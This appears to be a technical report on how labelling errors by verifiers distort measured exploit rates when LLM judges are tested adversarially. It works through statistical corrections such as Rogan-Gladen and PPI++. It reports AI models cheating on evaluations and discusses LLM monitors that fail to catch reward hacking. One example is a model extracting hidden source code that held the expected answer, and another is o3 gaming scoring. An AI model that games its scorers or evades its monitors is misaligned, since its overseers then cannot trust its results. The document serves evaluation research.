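# Verifier independence and labelling error in adversarial evaluation of AI models

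## Judges, exploits and the verifiers that label them

An adversarial evaluation tests an AI judge, usually a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' output against written standards. Researchers look for exploits, which are responses that score highly but lack the qualities those standards are meant to reward. The score alone cannot distinguish an exploit from a good answer, so the evaluation also needs a verifier, which can be a person, a program or, often, another LLM. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the measured exploit rate depends on how many they make and whether they make them on the same responses as the judge.

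The way runs are labelled sometimes decides the result. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what frontier AI models can do, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. Sol cheated a lot, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Excluding those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as legitimate successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours.

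The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR fits a curve of success probability against task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%, so relabelling runs on long tasks can change that length substantially. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It wrote the post under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, and states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

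METR did not explain in that post how it had detected the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its general procedure, in which suspicious runs are flagged by LLMs, by keyword searches and by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide on any re-scoring. METR (2025) used similar methods to assemble MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts, for which people manually reviewed 2,690 runs. In these evaluations, an automatic scorer acts as the judge, and the flagging and human review together act as the verifier.

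### Why a judge cannot label its own failures

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where a language model with parameters $\theta$ takes $n$ samples $X_n$ and an evaluation context $C$, and returns a result $R$. The result is an absolute score for one sample, a comparison for two, and a ranking for more. The context contains the instructions and any standards the judge should apply. Each standard is called a criterion, and a set of criteria is called a rubric. Because the rubric is part of the input, editing it changes how the judge evaluates samples. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats one model with two different rubrics as two evaluators.

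Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to a response that deserved 3. Asking the same judge whether the 8 was right is unlikely to reveal the error, because whatever caused it is still in the text. If evaluators treat the judge's scores as the truth, no response can count as overscored, so the number of exploits is zero by definition.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in how LLM judges check fine-grained rubric items, and majority voting brought consistent but diminishing gains. A judge that reliably mistakes confidence for accuracy will do so in every round. Adding other judges has a similar limit. "Agreement is not validity", as Roy and colleagues put it, because several judges can agree on the same misreading of a criterion.

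*RoPoLL* (2026) formalises the problem that nobody can observe the true label of a response. Evaluators have to use a reference protocol instead, such as expert annotation, a pooled human judgement or a designated reference model, and the judges under study never receive its labels. A verifier is a reference protocol for deciding whether a response deserved its high score. Its answer is treated as the true label but can be wrong.

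### One response, start to finish

Roy and colleagues use the example of a shop that gives customers 30 days to return electronics to illustrate how a vague criterion can fail. A judge asked for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may reward a fluent answer that makes up a 60-day window. The rest of the story is invented.

The attacker, here another language model, receives the customer's question, the criterion, and instructions to score well while breaking the criterion's intent. It writes a warm, well-organised reply saying that the customer has 60 days from delivery, gets a full refund and can print a prepaid label. The judge reads the question, the reply and the criterion. It gives the reply a 9 because the prose is good and nothing in its input contradicts the 60 days. An attack fails if its score is below the evaluators' threshold (say 7). This one clears it, so the reply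 goes to the verifier.

If the verifier has the shop's policy, it can catch the error and label the reply an exploit. The attempt then counts towards a figure such as the Verified Fool Rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge scores highly and the verifier labels as exploits. If the verifier has only the question and the reply, it is in much the same position as the judge, and it may well pass the reply as genuine because sixty days is a plausible return period. This is a false negative, and the exploit is left out of the count.

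A verifier can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose another reply gives the correct answer of 30 days but adds headings, bullet points and an executive summary. A verifier told to be suspicious of padding might flag it, and this false positive would raise the measured exploit rate even though the response deserved its score.

### What evaluators withhold

Diagnostic medicine has long had a rule that whoever reads a trusted reference test should not know the result of the new test being checked against it, because knowing that result can pull the reading towards it. In an adversarial evaluation, the judge is the new test and the verifier is the reference. A judge's verdict comes with more context than a blood test result, and evaluators can withhold at least five things from the verifier: the criterion, the judge's score, the judge's reasoning, the attack strategy and a reference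 answer.

Withholding the criterion is meant to stop the verifier from repeating the judge's misreading. An attack of this kind works on the wording of the criterion, and a second model that reads the same wording may fall into the same gap. A criterion-blind verifier has to form its own view of whether the answer is any good. The price is that it may object to things the criterion never asked for, or overlook a violation that only the criterion makes visible. (The name "verifier" is no guide to the design. In *Rubricon* (2026) the "verifier" receives a response and a single criterion and decides whether the response satisfies it, which in an adversarial evaluation is the judge's job.)

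The reason to hide the score is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand biases a later judgement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), in its review of earlier work on LLM judges, lists reference scores among the cues that move verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests for this effect under three conditions: no information about earlier grading, a note that the response is a revision, and fuller metadata that includes a prior score. It also examines whether the judge's shift depends on the size of the prior score or appears abruptly once any such metadata is present. If the shift is abrupt, telling a verifier that the response "scored highly" could bias its verdict even without an exact number. A verifier is not score-blind if it receives only high-scoring responses and is told so in its instructions.

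Evaluators can measure such an effect by deleting one item and changing nothing else. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), for example, the original judge prompt contained a block with the expected score range, derived from human results. The researchers removed that block and had the same three judges rescore byte-identical responses with the same rubric.

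The judge's reasoning is probably riskier to pass on to a verifier than its score, because it also contains an argument. The studies that *Grounded but Not Immune* reviews found that LLM judges confirmed a hypothesis in their prompt, inflated scores after appeals to authority, and gave way to simulated peer pressure. A paragraph from the judge explaining why a reply earned a 9 could bias a verifier in all of these ways. The reviewed studies concern judges that read transcripts and cannot investigate for themselves, as is the case for most LLM verifiers of single responses.

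Hiding the attack strategy from the verifier also guards against the reverse error, in which a good answer is labelled false. An attacker told to mix truth with subtle falsehood sometimes fails and produces a good answer. A verifier that knows about those instructions has reason to expect a falsehood and may report one that isn't there. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found a related effect, in which revealing who wrote a response shifts judges' scores by amounts that depend on the content. Deleting the author's name may not be enough, because the paper acknowledges that a model might infer authorship from style alone. Its proposed protocol records a cryptographic commitment to each score before anyone reveals the identities, which at least lets outsiders check a claim that the scoring was blind.

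Whether to give the verifier a reference answer is harder to decide. A verifier that has one may mark down good responses because they look different from it, but without it the verifier may lack the single fact that matters, as with the 60 days. Roy and colleagues give their verifier a reference answer and withhold the attack strategy, which seems a reasonable trade-off when the likely exploits are factual.

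### Three meanings of "independent"

People call a verifier independent for at least three different reasons, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The kinds of blindness above concern information: the verifier does not see what the judge saw or said. Statistical independence concerns errors. Given the true label $Y$ of a response, knowing that the judge erred should say nothing about whether the verifier errs:

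$$P(\text{verifier errs} \mid \text{judge errs}, Y) = P(\text{verifier errs} \mid Y)$$

Hiding the judge's score from a verifier does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Two models trained on similar text may both overrate fluent prose, and deleting fields from a prompt does not remove a weakness in the weights. By contrast, a ten-line program that looks up the return policy and compares two numbers will not share the judge's bias toward fluent prose, even if its input includes the judge's score. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on getting content into AI-generated answers, recommends both using different model families for the generator and judge and blinding the judge to the experimental condition. It rightly lists these separately because they address different problems.

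Errors shared by the judge and the verifier are especially harmful here because the verifier labels only responses that the judge scored highly. Every true exploit it receives is therefore one the judge got wrong. A verifier that catches most exploits in general may catch far fewer of these if it shares the judge's errors.

In the remaining sense, a verifier is independent if nobody is optimising against it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) warns about using an LLM monitor to check a model's work and penalising the model in training whenever the monitor catches it cheating. This discourages some cheating but rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. Even if the monitor was fully blinded and accurate when built, its error rate will rise on the cases that matter. METR suggests patching the exploit in the scoring function instead. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of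 attacks over several conversational turns, the attacker sees only the text of the target model's replies and never the judges' scores, so it cannot adapt to them. It makes sense to withhold a verifier's labels for the same reason.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 responses clear the judge's threshold, 40 of them are real exploits, and the verifier correctly labels 90% of the exploits and 90% of the non-exploits.

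| | Truly an exploit | Truly genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags it | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Verifier passes it | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 6 genuine responses that the verifier wrongly flags are false positives, and the 4 exploits it misses are false negatives. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of exploits that the verifier flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine responses that it wrongly flags, 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 36 of 42, or about 86%. Prevalence is the true share of exploits, here 40%, which is close to the 42% of responses that the verifier flags.

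The closeness is luck. If only 10 of the 100 responses were exploits, the same verifier would flag 9 exploits and 9 genuine responses. Its precision would fall to 50%, and estimating prevalence from its flags would give 18%, nearly double the true 10%. Evaluators who know the verifier's error rates can correct for this, but a precision figure alone does not carry over from one set of responses to another.

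Real prevalence can be much lower still. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one suite of software tasks. In 1,000 runs at that rate, the verifier in the table would flag about 6 of the 7 real cases, along with about 99 honest runs. METR reported very high false-positive rates for both of its detection methods, an LLM monitor and a search for anomalously high scores, and used them only to pick out runs for manual review. It probably meant that most flags were wrong, i.e. that precision was low, because a method that flagged most honest runs would be useless as a filter.

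METR also compared the two methods on one set of runs. Both found the same two cases, the monitor found two more, and the score search found one that the monitor missed. The monitor therefore caught four of the five known cases, and the score search caught three. True recall can be no higher than this, and it is lower if both methods missed any cases. Five cases are very few, and METR called the monitor crude. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says it has since improved its automated monitors.

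Measuring a verifier's labelling error assumes that each run has a true label. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers, on the false assumption that they were accessible. METR counted these runs as cheating, but granted that it isn't clear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. A verifier that labelled the runs honest would have made a false negative under METR's rule, but no error under a rule that counts only cheating that could have worked.

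## How labelling errors change a measured exploit rate

The verifier in the earlier worked example flagged 42% of responses when 40% were exploits, and 18% when 10% were. Both figures come from one formula. Let $\pi$ be the true share of exploits among the responses the verifier labels, $r$ its recall and $\varphi$ its false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share $r\pi$ of the responses and false flags a share $\varphi(1-\pi)$, so the share flagged is

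$$f = r\pi + \varphi(1-\pi) = \varphi + (r-\varphi)\,\pi$$

For that verifier, with $r = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.1$, this gives $f = 0.1 + 0.8\pi$. A set with no exploits has a measured rate of 10%, and a ten-point change in the true rate changes the measured rate by only eight points. Statisticians call the slope $r-\varphi$ Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags exploits and genuine responses equally often.

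Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect, and show where the bias changes direction. In the notation used here, the measured rate equals the true rate only when $\pi = \varphi/(1-r+\varphi)$. It is too high when $\pi$ is below that crossover and too low when $\pi$ is above it. The crossover for the 90%/10% verifier is 50%, which is why its measured rate was close to the true rate at 40% but much too high at 10%. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its crossover is 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is lower than that.

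### Inverting the formula

Evaluators who know $r$ and $\varphi$ can solve for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{f-\varphi}{r-\varphi}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction, now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 for disease screening. With $f = 0.18$, it gives $(0.18-0.1)/0.8 = 0.10$, which is the true rate.

The inversion fails when $J = 0$, because the verifier flags the same share of responses whatever the true rate is and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore makes $J \neq 0$ a condition of its large-sample results. In practice, the corrected estimate becomes unreliable well before $J$ reaches zero, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies sampling error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier epidemiological work showing that the variance of the estimate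 grows with $1/J^2$ and that the corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one.

The amount of calibration data the correction needs also depends on $J$. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge equally accurate on both classes, the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set passes a certain size. By their formula, that size is about 3 labels if the judge is right 90% of the time, 30 at 60%, and 110 at 55%. These are minimums for reducing bias, and a usefully narrow interval requires many more labels.

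The formula can also return impossible values. If $\varphi$ is 26% and the verifier flags 20% of responses, the estimated exploit rate is negative. Evaluators can truncate it to zero, but a clearly negative estimate is a sign that the verifier's error rates on these responses differ from those used in the formula.

### Correcting the Verified Fool Rate

Roy and colleagues measured a Verified Fool Rate (VFR) of 0.464 for their original criteria and 0.360 after rewriting them to resist exploits. Their verifier labelled only responses that the judge had scored at 7 or more out of 10. To check the verifier, three people labelled 42 high-scoring responses, and their majority vote gave 19 exploits and 23 genuine responses. The verifier flagged 16 of the 19 exploits and 6 of the 23 genuine responses, so its recall is $r = 0.842$, its false positive rate is $\varphi = 0.261$, and $J = r - \varphi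 = 0.581$.

The denominator of the VFR is all attack attempts, while the error formula applies only to the responses that reach the verifier. Converting between them requires the share $s$ of attacks that score at least 7. Assume that $s$ is 80% both before and after the rewrite. This number is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and Roy and colleagues did not measure it as such. The VFR is then $s f$, and the correction goes as follows:

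| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured VFR | 0.464 | 0.360 |
| Share of verified responses flagged, $f$ | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Corrected share of exploits, $\hat\pi$ | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Corrected VFR, $s\hat\pi$ | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The measured improvement is 0.10 and the corrected one is 0.18. The rewrite removed about 41% of successful exploits, compared with 22% when calculated from the raw figures. Constant labelling errors made the rewrite look less effective than it was because false flags raised the second measured rate more than the first. More of the responses were genuine by then, so more could be wrongly flagged.

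The 80% figure affects the corrected rates but not the difference between them. If every attack scored at least 7, the corrected rates would be 0.35 and 0.17. If 60% did, they would be 0.53 and 0.35. The difference is 0.18 in both cases because a constant $s$ cancels in the subtraction, leaving $0.104/J$.

Assuming that $s$ stayed the same is much less safe. The rewrites included score caps and instructions not to reward surface features, and a judge that follows them will probably give fewer high scores. If $s$ fell from 80% to 60%, the corrected VFR after the rewrite would be 0.35 and the improvement only 0.09, slightly less than the raw figures show. Part of the measured drop would then come from genuine responses that could not be wrongly flagged because they no longer reached the verifier.

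### When the verifier's errors change too

The same recall and false-positive rate went into both columns of that table. Rewriting a criterion changes what an attacker has to write to satisfy it, though, and a verifier may find the new responses easier or harder to label. Keeping $s$ at 80% and the original VFR at a corrected 0.44, the measured 0.360 is compatible with very different outcomes:

| Verifier after the rewrite | Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected VFR | Improvement |
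|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Misses more exploits | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Wrongly flags fewer genuine responses | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Wrongly flags more genuine responses | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

If recall fell to 60%, the rewrite only made the exploits harder to spot. The way Roy and colleagues choose their edits could allow this. They keep an edit only if it lowers the measured VFR on held-out samples without too much harm in other respects. An edit can do that by making the judge stricter about real violations or by steering the attacker towards violations that the verifier overlooks, and the measured VFR can't distinguish between the two.

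Fiedler studied this problem using questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two LLM judges marked the answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

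Both judges marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. For Gemma 4 31B, the other judge, it was 0.53 and 0.18. A single set of error rates was therefore wrong for at least one of the models, and dividing by $J$ enlarged the mistake. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with Mistral Large as the judge it gave an interval from −0.64 to +0.53, which is too wide to be useful.

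Comparing $J$ across the models gives some warning that a shared correction may be wrong. In biology, the intervals for the difference in $J$ clearly excluded zero for both judges. In mathematics they included zero, yet the shared correction made Gemma look 8.9 points worse with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when it was actually 0.3 points better. Fiedler therefore treats a stable $J$ as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration data. For a comparison of two rubrics, this means labelling some high-scoring responses from each, which saves less labelling than a shared calibration set would.

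### Why precision does not carry over

Roy and colleagues report a precision of 72.7% for their verifier when they discuss the limits of their method. Correcting the VFR with constant error rates gives an improvement of 0.18. Simply multiplying the VFR by the precision, on the reasoning that 73% of flags are real, gives 0.34 and 0.26, an improvement of only 0.08.

Multiplying by precision ignores the exploits that the verifier missed. It also ignores the dependence of precision on prevalence:

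$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi+\varphi(1-\pi)}$$

If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls as exploits become rarer. In the calibration set, 45% of responses were exploits and precision was 73%. Precision would be 80% at the corrected prevalence before the rewrite (55%) and 61% at the prevalence after it (33%). In a set with 10% exploits, the verifier would flag 32% of responses, and about three-quarters of those flags would be wrong (a precision of about 26%).

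When exploits are rare, false positives matter far more than missed exploits. At 10% prevalence, raising this verifier's recall to 100% would increase precision only from 26% to 30%, while halving its false-positive rate would increase precision to 42%. An evaluation of a fairly robust judge therefore needs a verifier with a very low false-positive rate, and a good F1 score on a balanced test set doesn't show that the rate is low enough.

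### How much 42 labels can establish

Recall of 16 in 19 and a false-positive rate of 6 in 23 are rough estimates. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, is 62% to 94% for recall, 13% to 46% for the false-positive rate, and 52% to 87% for precision.

Lee and colleagues give a method for carrying this uncertainty into the corrected rate. It adds one success and one failure to each calibration count, combines the sampling errors of $r$, $\varphi$ and $f$, and divides by the adjusted $J$. They wrote it for correct and incorrect answers, but it works unchanged with "exploit" as the positive class. Roy and colleagues ran 500 attacks per criterion, so the sampling error in $f$ is small enough to ignore here. Keeping $s$ at 80%, the 95% intervals for the corrected VFR are

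- before the rewrite: 0.27 to 0.64
- after the rewrite: 0.04 to 0.44.

The same two error rates enter both estimates, so if $\varphi$ is too low, both estimates are too high. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that the rewrite may have failed. With constant error rates, the improvement is $0.104/J$, and almost all the uncertainty about it comes from $J$. A score-based interval for $J$ runs from 0.28 to 0.75, which puts the improvement between 0.14 and 0.37. Under these assumptions, the rewrite helped by more than the raw figures show. The assumptions are the weak part of this argument, and no interval of this kind accounts for the possibility that they are wrong.

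To estimate each corrected VFR to within 0.05, evaluators would need a calibration set of about 460 responses before the rewrite and 590 after it, split evenly between exploits and genuine responses. An even split is not always best, so Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels according to the error rates in that sample. When few responses are exploits, most of the labels should go to genuine responses, because the false-positive rate then causes most of the uncertainty.

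### Ordinary responses and adversarial ones

A larger calibration set would not help if it contained the wrong kind of response. Roy and colleagues drew 25 of their 42 items from the attacker's output and 17 from ordinary model responses. Of the 23 genuine responses, 17 were the ordinary ones. The other 6 came from the attacker, which had tried to cheat but, in the annotators' judgement, wrote a good answer instead.

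The VFR is measured only on the attacker's responses, so the relevant false-positive rate is the rate on failed attacks. The calibration set has six failed attacks, but the published counts pool them with the ordinary responses and so don't show how many of the six the verifier wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged none, the corrected VFR would fall from 0.55 before the rewrite to 0.43 after it. If it wrongly flagged two, the corrected VFR would fall from 0.39 to 0.18. If it wrongly flagged three, the false-positive rate would be 50%, which is higher than the 45% of responses flagged after the rewrite, and the formula would give a negative exploit rate.

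Roy and colleagues describe the false positives as mostly correct but stylistically suspicious. Failed attacks seem more likely than ordinary answers to fit that description, because the attacker wrote them to look good in ways the criterion rewards. If so, 26% is too low, both corrected VFRs are too high, and the improvement is larger than 0.18. This remains a guess because there are only six responses.

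Recall has a similar problem, even though all 19 exploits came from an attacker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that reward language models during training. It uses "false positive" for a bad response that the checker accepts, which is a false negative in the terms used here. One checker in the survey, which had no reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter.

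So both error rates can change by a large factor even when the checker stays the same. A recall of 17% and a false-positive rate of 26% would make $J$ negative, and the "correction" would turn a rise in exploits into an apparent fall. The survey's figures come from tasks with checkable answers, so they may not apply to open-ended responses, but they suggest that evaluators should recalibrate when they switch to a stronger attacker. The safest calibration sample is a random draw from the responses whose exploit rate is being measured.

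### False positives under repeated search

An attacker that tries many responses gives the verifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a criterion is sound, the attacker produces 50 harmless responses that all score highly, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5%. If its errors are independent across responses, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-0.95^{50} = 0.92$$

The VFR is an average over attempts, so it stays near 5% for such a criterion regardless of the number of attempts. But if evaluators count a criterion as broken when any attack on it is labelled a success, they would call 92% of sound criteria broken. At the 26% false-positive rate of Roy and colleagues' verifier, ten attempts would be enough to reach 95%.

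However, false flags are not usually independent. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which checker failures on eight responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, perhaps partly because some prompts are harder. If the verifier's false flags clustered that strongly, and false-positive rates varied across prompts in a beta distribution with a mean of 5%, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 tries on one prompt would fall to about 19%. But the false flags would be concentrated on a few prompts, where they would recur when someone reran the attack, just as a real exploit would.

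Search becomes more dangerous when the attacker learns from the results. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which an attacker can't learn, from systematic ones, which it can because they depend on some property of the response, such as a keyword. They cite an attack on the unit tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The attack found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The tests were the judge in that case, and each success was a real exploit because the patches were known to be wrong. An attacker rewarded whenever the verifier flags an exploit would search for the verifier's false positives just as effectively.

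Rechecking each flagged response reduces false positives. If the second check also has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent of the first check's, the chance that at least one of the 50 harmless responses is flagged twice is 12%. Asking the same model the same question again would not remove systematic errors.

### The responses nobody verifies

Verifying only the high-scoring responses saves money and does not change the VFR, because an attack that scores below 7 counts as zero whatever its true quality. The calibration set should also be limited to responses that score at least 7, as Roy and colleagues' was, because the verifier may err at different rates on low-scoring responses.

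Evaluators can't measure how often the judge catches exploits or how often it wrongly rejects genuine responses. Take 100 attacks before the rewrite, with the corrected figures from above. Of the 80 that score at least 7, 44 are exploits and 36 are genuine. The other 20 have no labels. If all 20 are exploits, the judge caught 20 of 64 exploits and rejected no genuine responses. If all 20 are genuine, it caught no exploits and wrongly rejected 20 of 56 genuine responses, or 36%. The VFR is 0.44 in both cases. Diagnostic medicine has the same problem, known as partial verification, when only patients who test positive get the definitive test.

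A rewrite could therefore lower the VFR just by making the judge harsher. A judge that gives every response a 3 has a VFR of zero. Roy and colleagues also check how well the judge predicts which of two responses people prefer, and its accuracy hardly changed with the rewrite, from 65.0% to 64.9%. This check gives some protection, but it would miss uniform harshness, because a judge that takes two points off every response still ranks pairs in the same order. Labelling a random tenth of the low-scoring responses and counting each one ten times would give a direct estimate of wrongful rejections.

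### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Rogan–Gladen uses human labels to estimate the verifier's error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues took a different route in 2023 with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to estimate how far off the verifier is on average. Evaluators run the verifier on everything, have people label a random sample, and adjust the verifier's overall rate by the average gap between human and verifier labels in the sample. Fiedler writes the refined version, PPI++, in a form that amounts to

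$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(f - f_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the exploit rate according to the human labels, $f_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same sample that the verifier flags, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight the verifier gets. The original method has $\lambda = 1$. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. For a verifier like Roy and colleagues', that is about 0.59. As $J$ approaches zero so does $\lambda$, and the estimate falls back on the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen, by contrast, is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1/J$, which is why it becomes unstable with a poor verifier.

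The two methods rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues simulated a calibration set with a different prevalence from the test set but the same judge error rates, and found that prediction-powered inference became biased while Rogan–Gladen did not. If the error rates differ instead, Rogan–Gladen is biased, but prediction-powered inference remains sound as long as the human labels come from a random sample of the responses under study. According to Fiedler's summary, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen.

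PPI++ looks like the better choice for adversarial evaluations because new attacks are likely to change the verifier's error rates, but it needs separate human labels for each rubric. Using Roy and colleagues' 42 labels for both rubrics with $\lambda = 1$ would subtract the same amount from each rate and leave the improvement at 0.104. A bad judge can still make PPI++ estimates inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

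There is also a limit to how many human labels a verifier can save. Even with unlimited free verifier labels, PPI++ reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a factor of $1-\rho^2$ at best, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verifier and human labels. For Roy and colleagues' verifier at the corrected prevalence before the rewrite, $\rho$ is about 0.59. That gives the following comparison for 42 human labels, if the verifier's error rates hold:

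| Use of 42 human labels | Equivalent number of direct human labels |
|---|---|
| Label 42 random high-scoring attacks, no verifier | 42 |
| PPI++ with unlimited verifier labels | about 64 |
| Rogan–Gladen with unlimited verifier labels | about 22 |

Under PPI++, using the verifier reduces the number of human labels needed by about a third, and halving it would require a correlation of 0.71. For a single rubric, having people label the attacks directly would be more precise than using the verifier with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction is worthwhile only if the same 42 labels can be used for many rubrics, which again requires stable error rates.

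Lee and colleagues work out when a judge corrected by Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, with a true rate of 50%, a judge equally accurate on both classes must be right about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. The corrected 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena still contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

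Other recent methods try to make better use of what evaluators know about the verifier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. A stratified version lets those rates vary across kinds of output, which would suit a verifier that judges invented facts well but padded answers badly.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) instead reduces the number of human labels needed to compare a new version of a model with the old one. Cases where the two versions agree contribute nothing to the difference between them, so people label only disagreements. A judge model can prioritise the disagreements that look most suspicious, as long as each one keeps some minimum chance of being labelled and the judge decides before the label is collected. A biased judge then wastes labels, but the statistical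 guarantee still holds. Comparing two rubrics this way would require scoring the same responses under both. An attacker that reads the rubric writes new responses for each version, so the saving would apply only to a fixed set of attacks, which doesn't test how an attacker would adapt to the rewritten rubric.

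## Verifiers that see the criteria compared with verifiers that do not

Suppose a patient who takes blood thinners asks a medical chatbot about ibuprofen, and one criterion requires the reply to recommend consulting a healthcare provider. One reply wrongly says the combination is harmless, then suggests seeing a doctor. Another correctly warns of bleeding and suggests paracetamol instead, but does not mention a doctor. A careless judge would give both replies credit.

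A verifier that sees the criterion passes the dangerous reply because it recommends a doctor, and flags the good one because it doesn't. A verifier that doesn't see the criterion flags the dangerous reply and passes the good one. Both are correct, because the first checks whether the reply meets the criterion and the second checks whether the reply is good.

An adversarial evaluation needs to establish whether a reply defeats the criterion's purpose. Neither kind of verifier tests this directly. A verifier that sees the criterion passes whatever its wording permits, and one that does not see it may flag replies that are merely mediocre or oddly written.

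### Training against a weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied both kinds of check to the same models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge marks each one against a rubric for that prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody is deliberately attacking the judge, but training works like a search for exploits because it reinforces any answer the judge overrates. (The paper calls the model that scores answers during training a "verifier". It does the judge's job, so "training judge" is the clearer name here.)

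The four main runs used either medical or science questions, with either a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was the verifier. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. The weak judge wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of all judgements, so the chance of wrongly crediting an unmet criterion is higher.

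Every 25 training steps, the panel re-scored the model's answers to 300 test prompts in each domain, using the same rubric and grading instructions as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked what share of the credit the model had just gained was undeserved. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but did not at the previous one, and $U_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and the panel unanimously rejects four and splits on a fifth, the exploitation rate is 40%.

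| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

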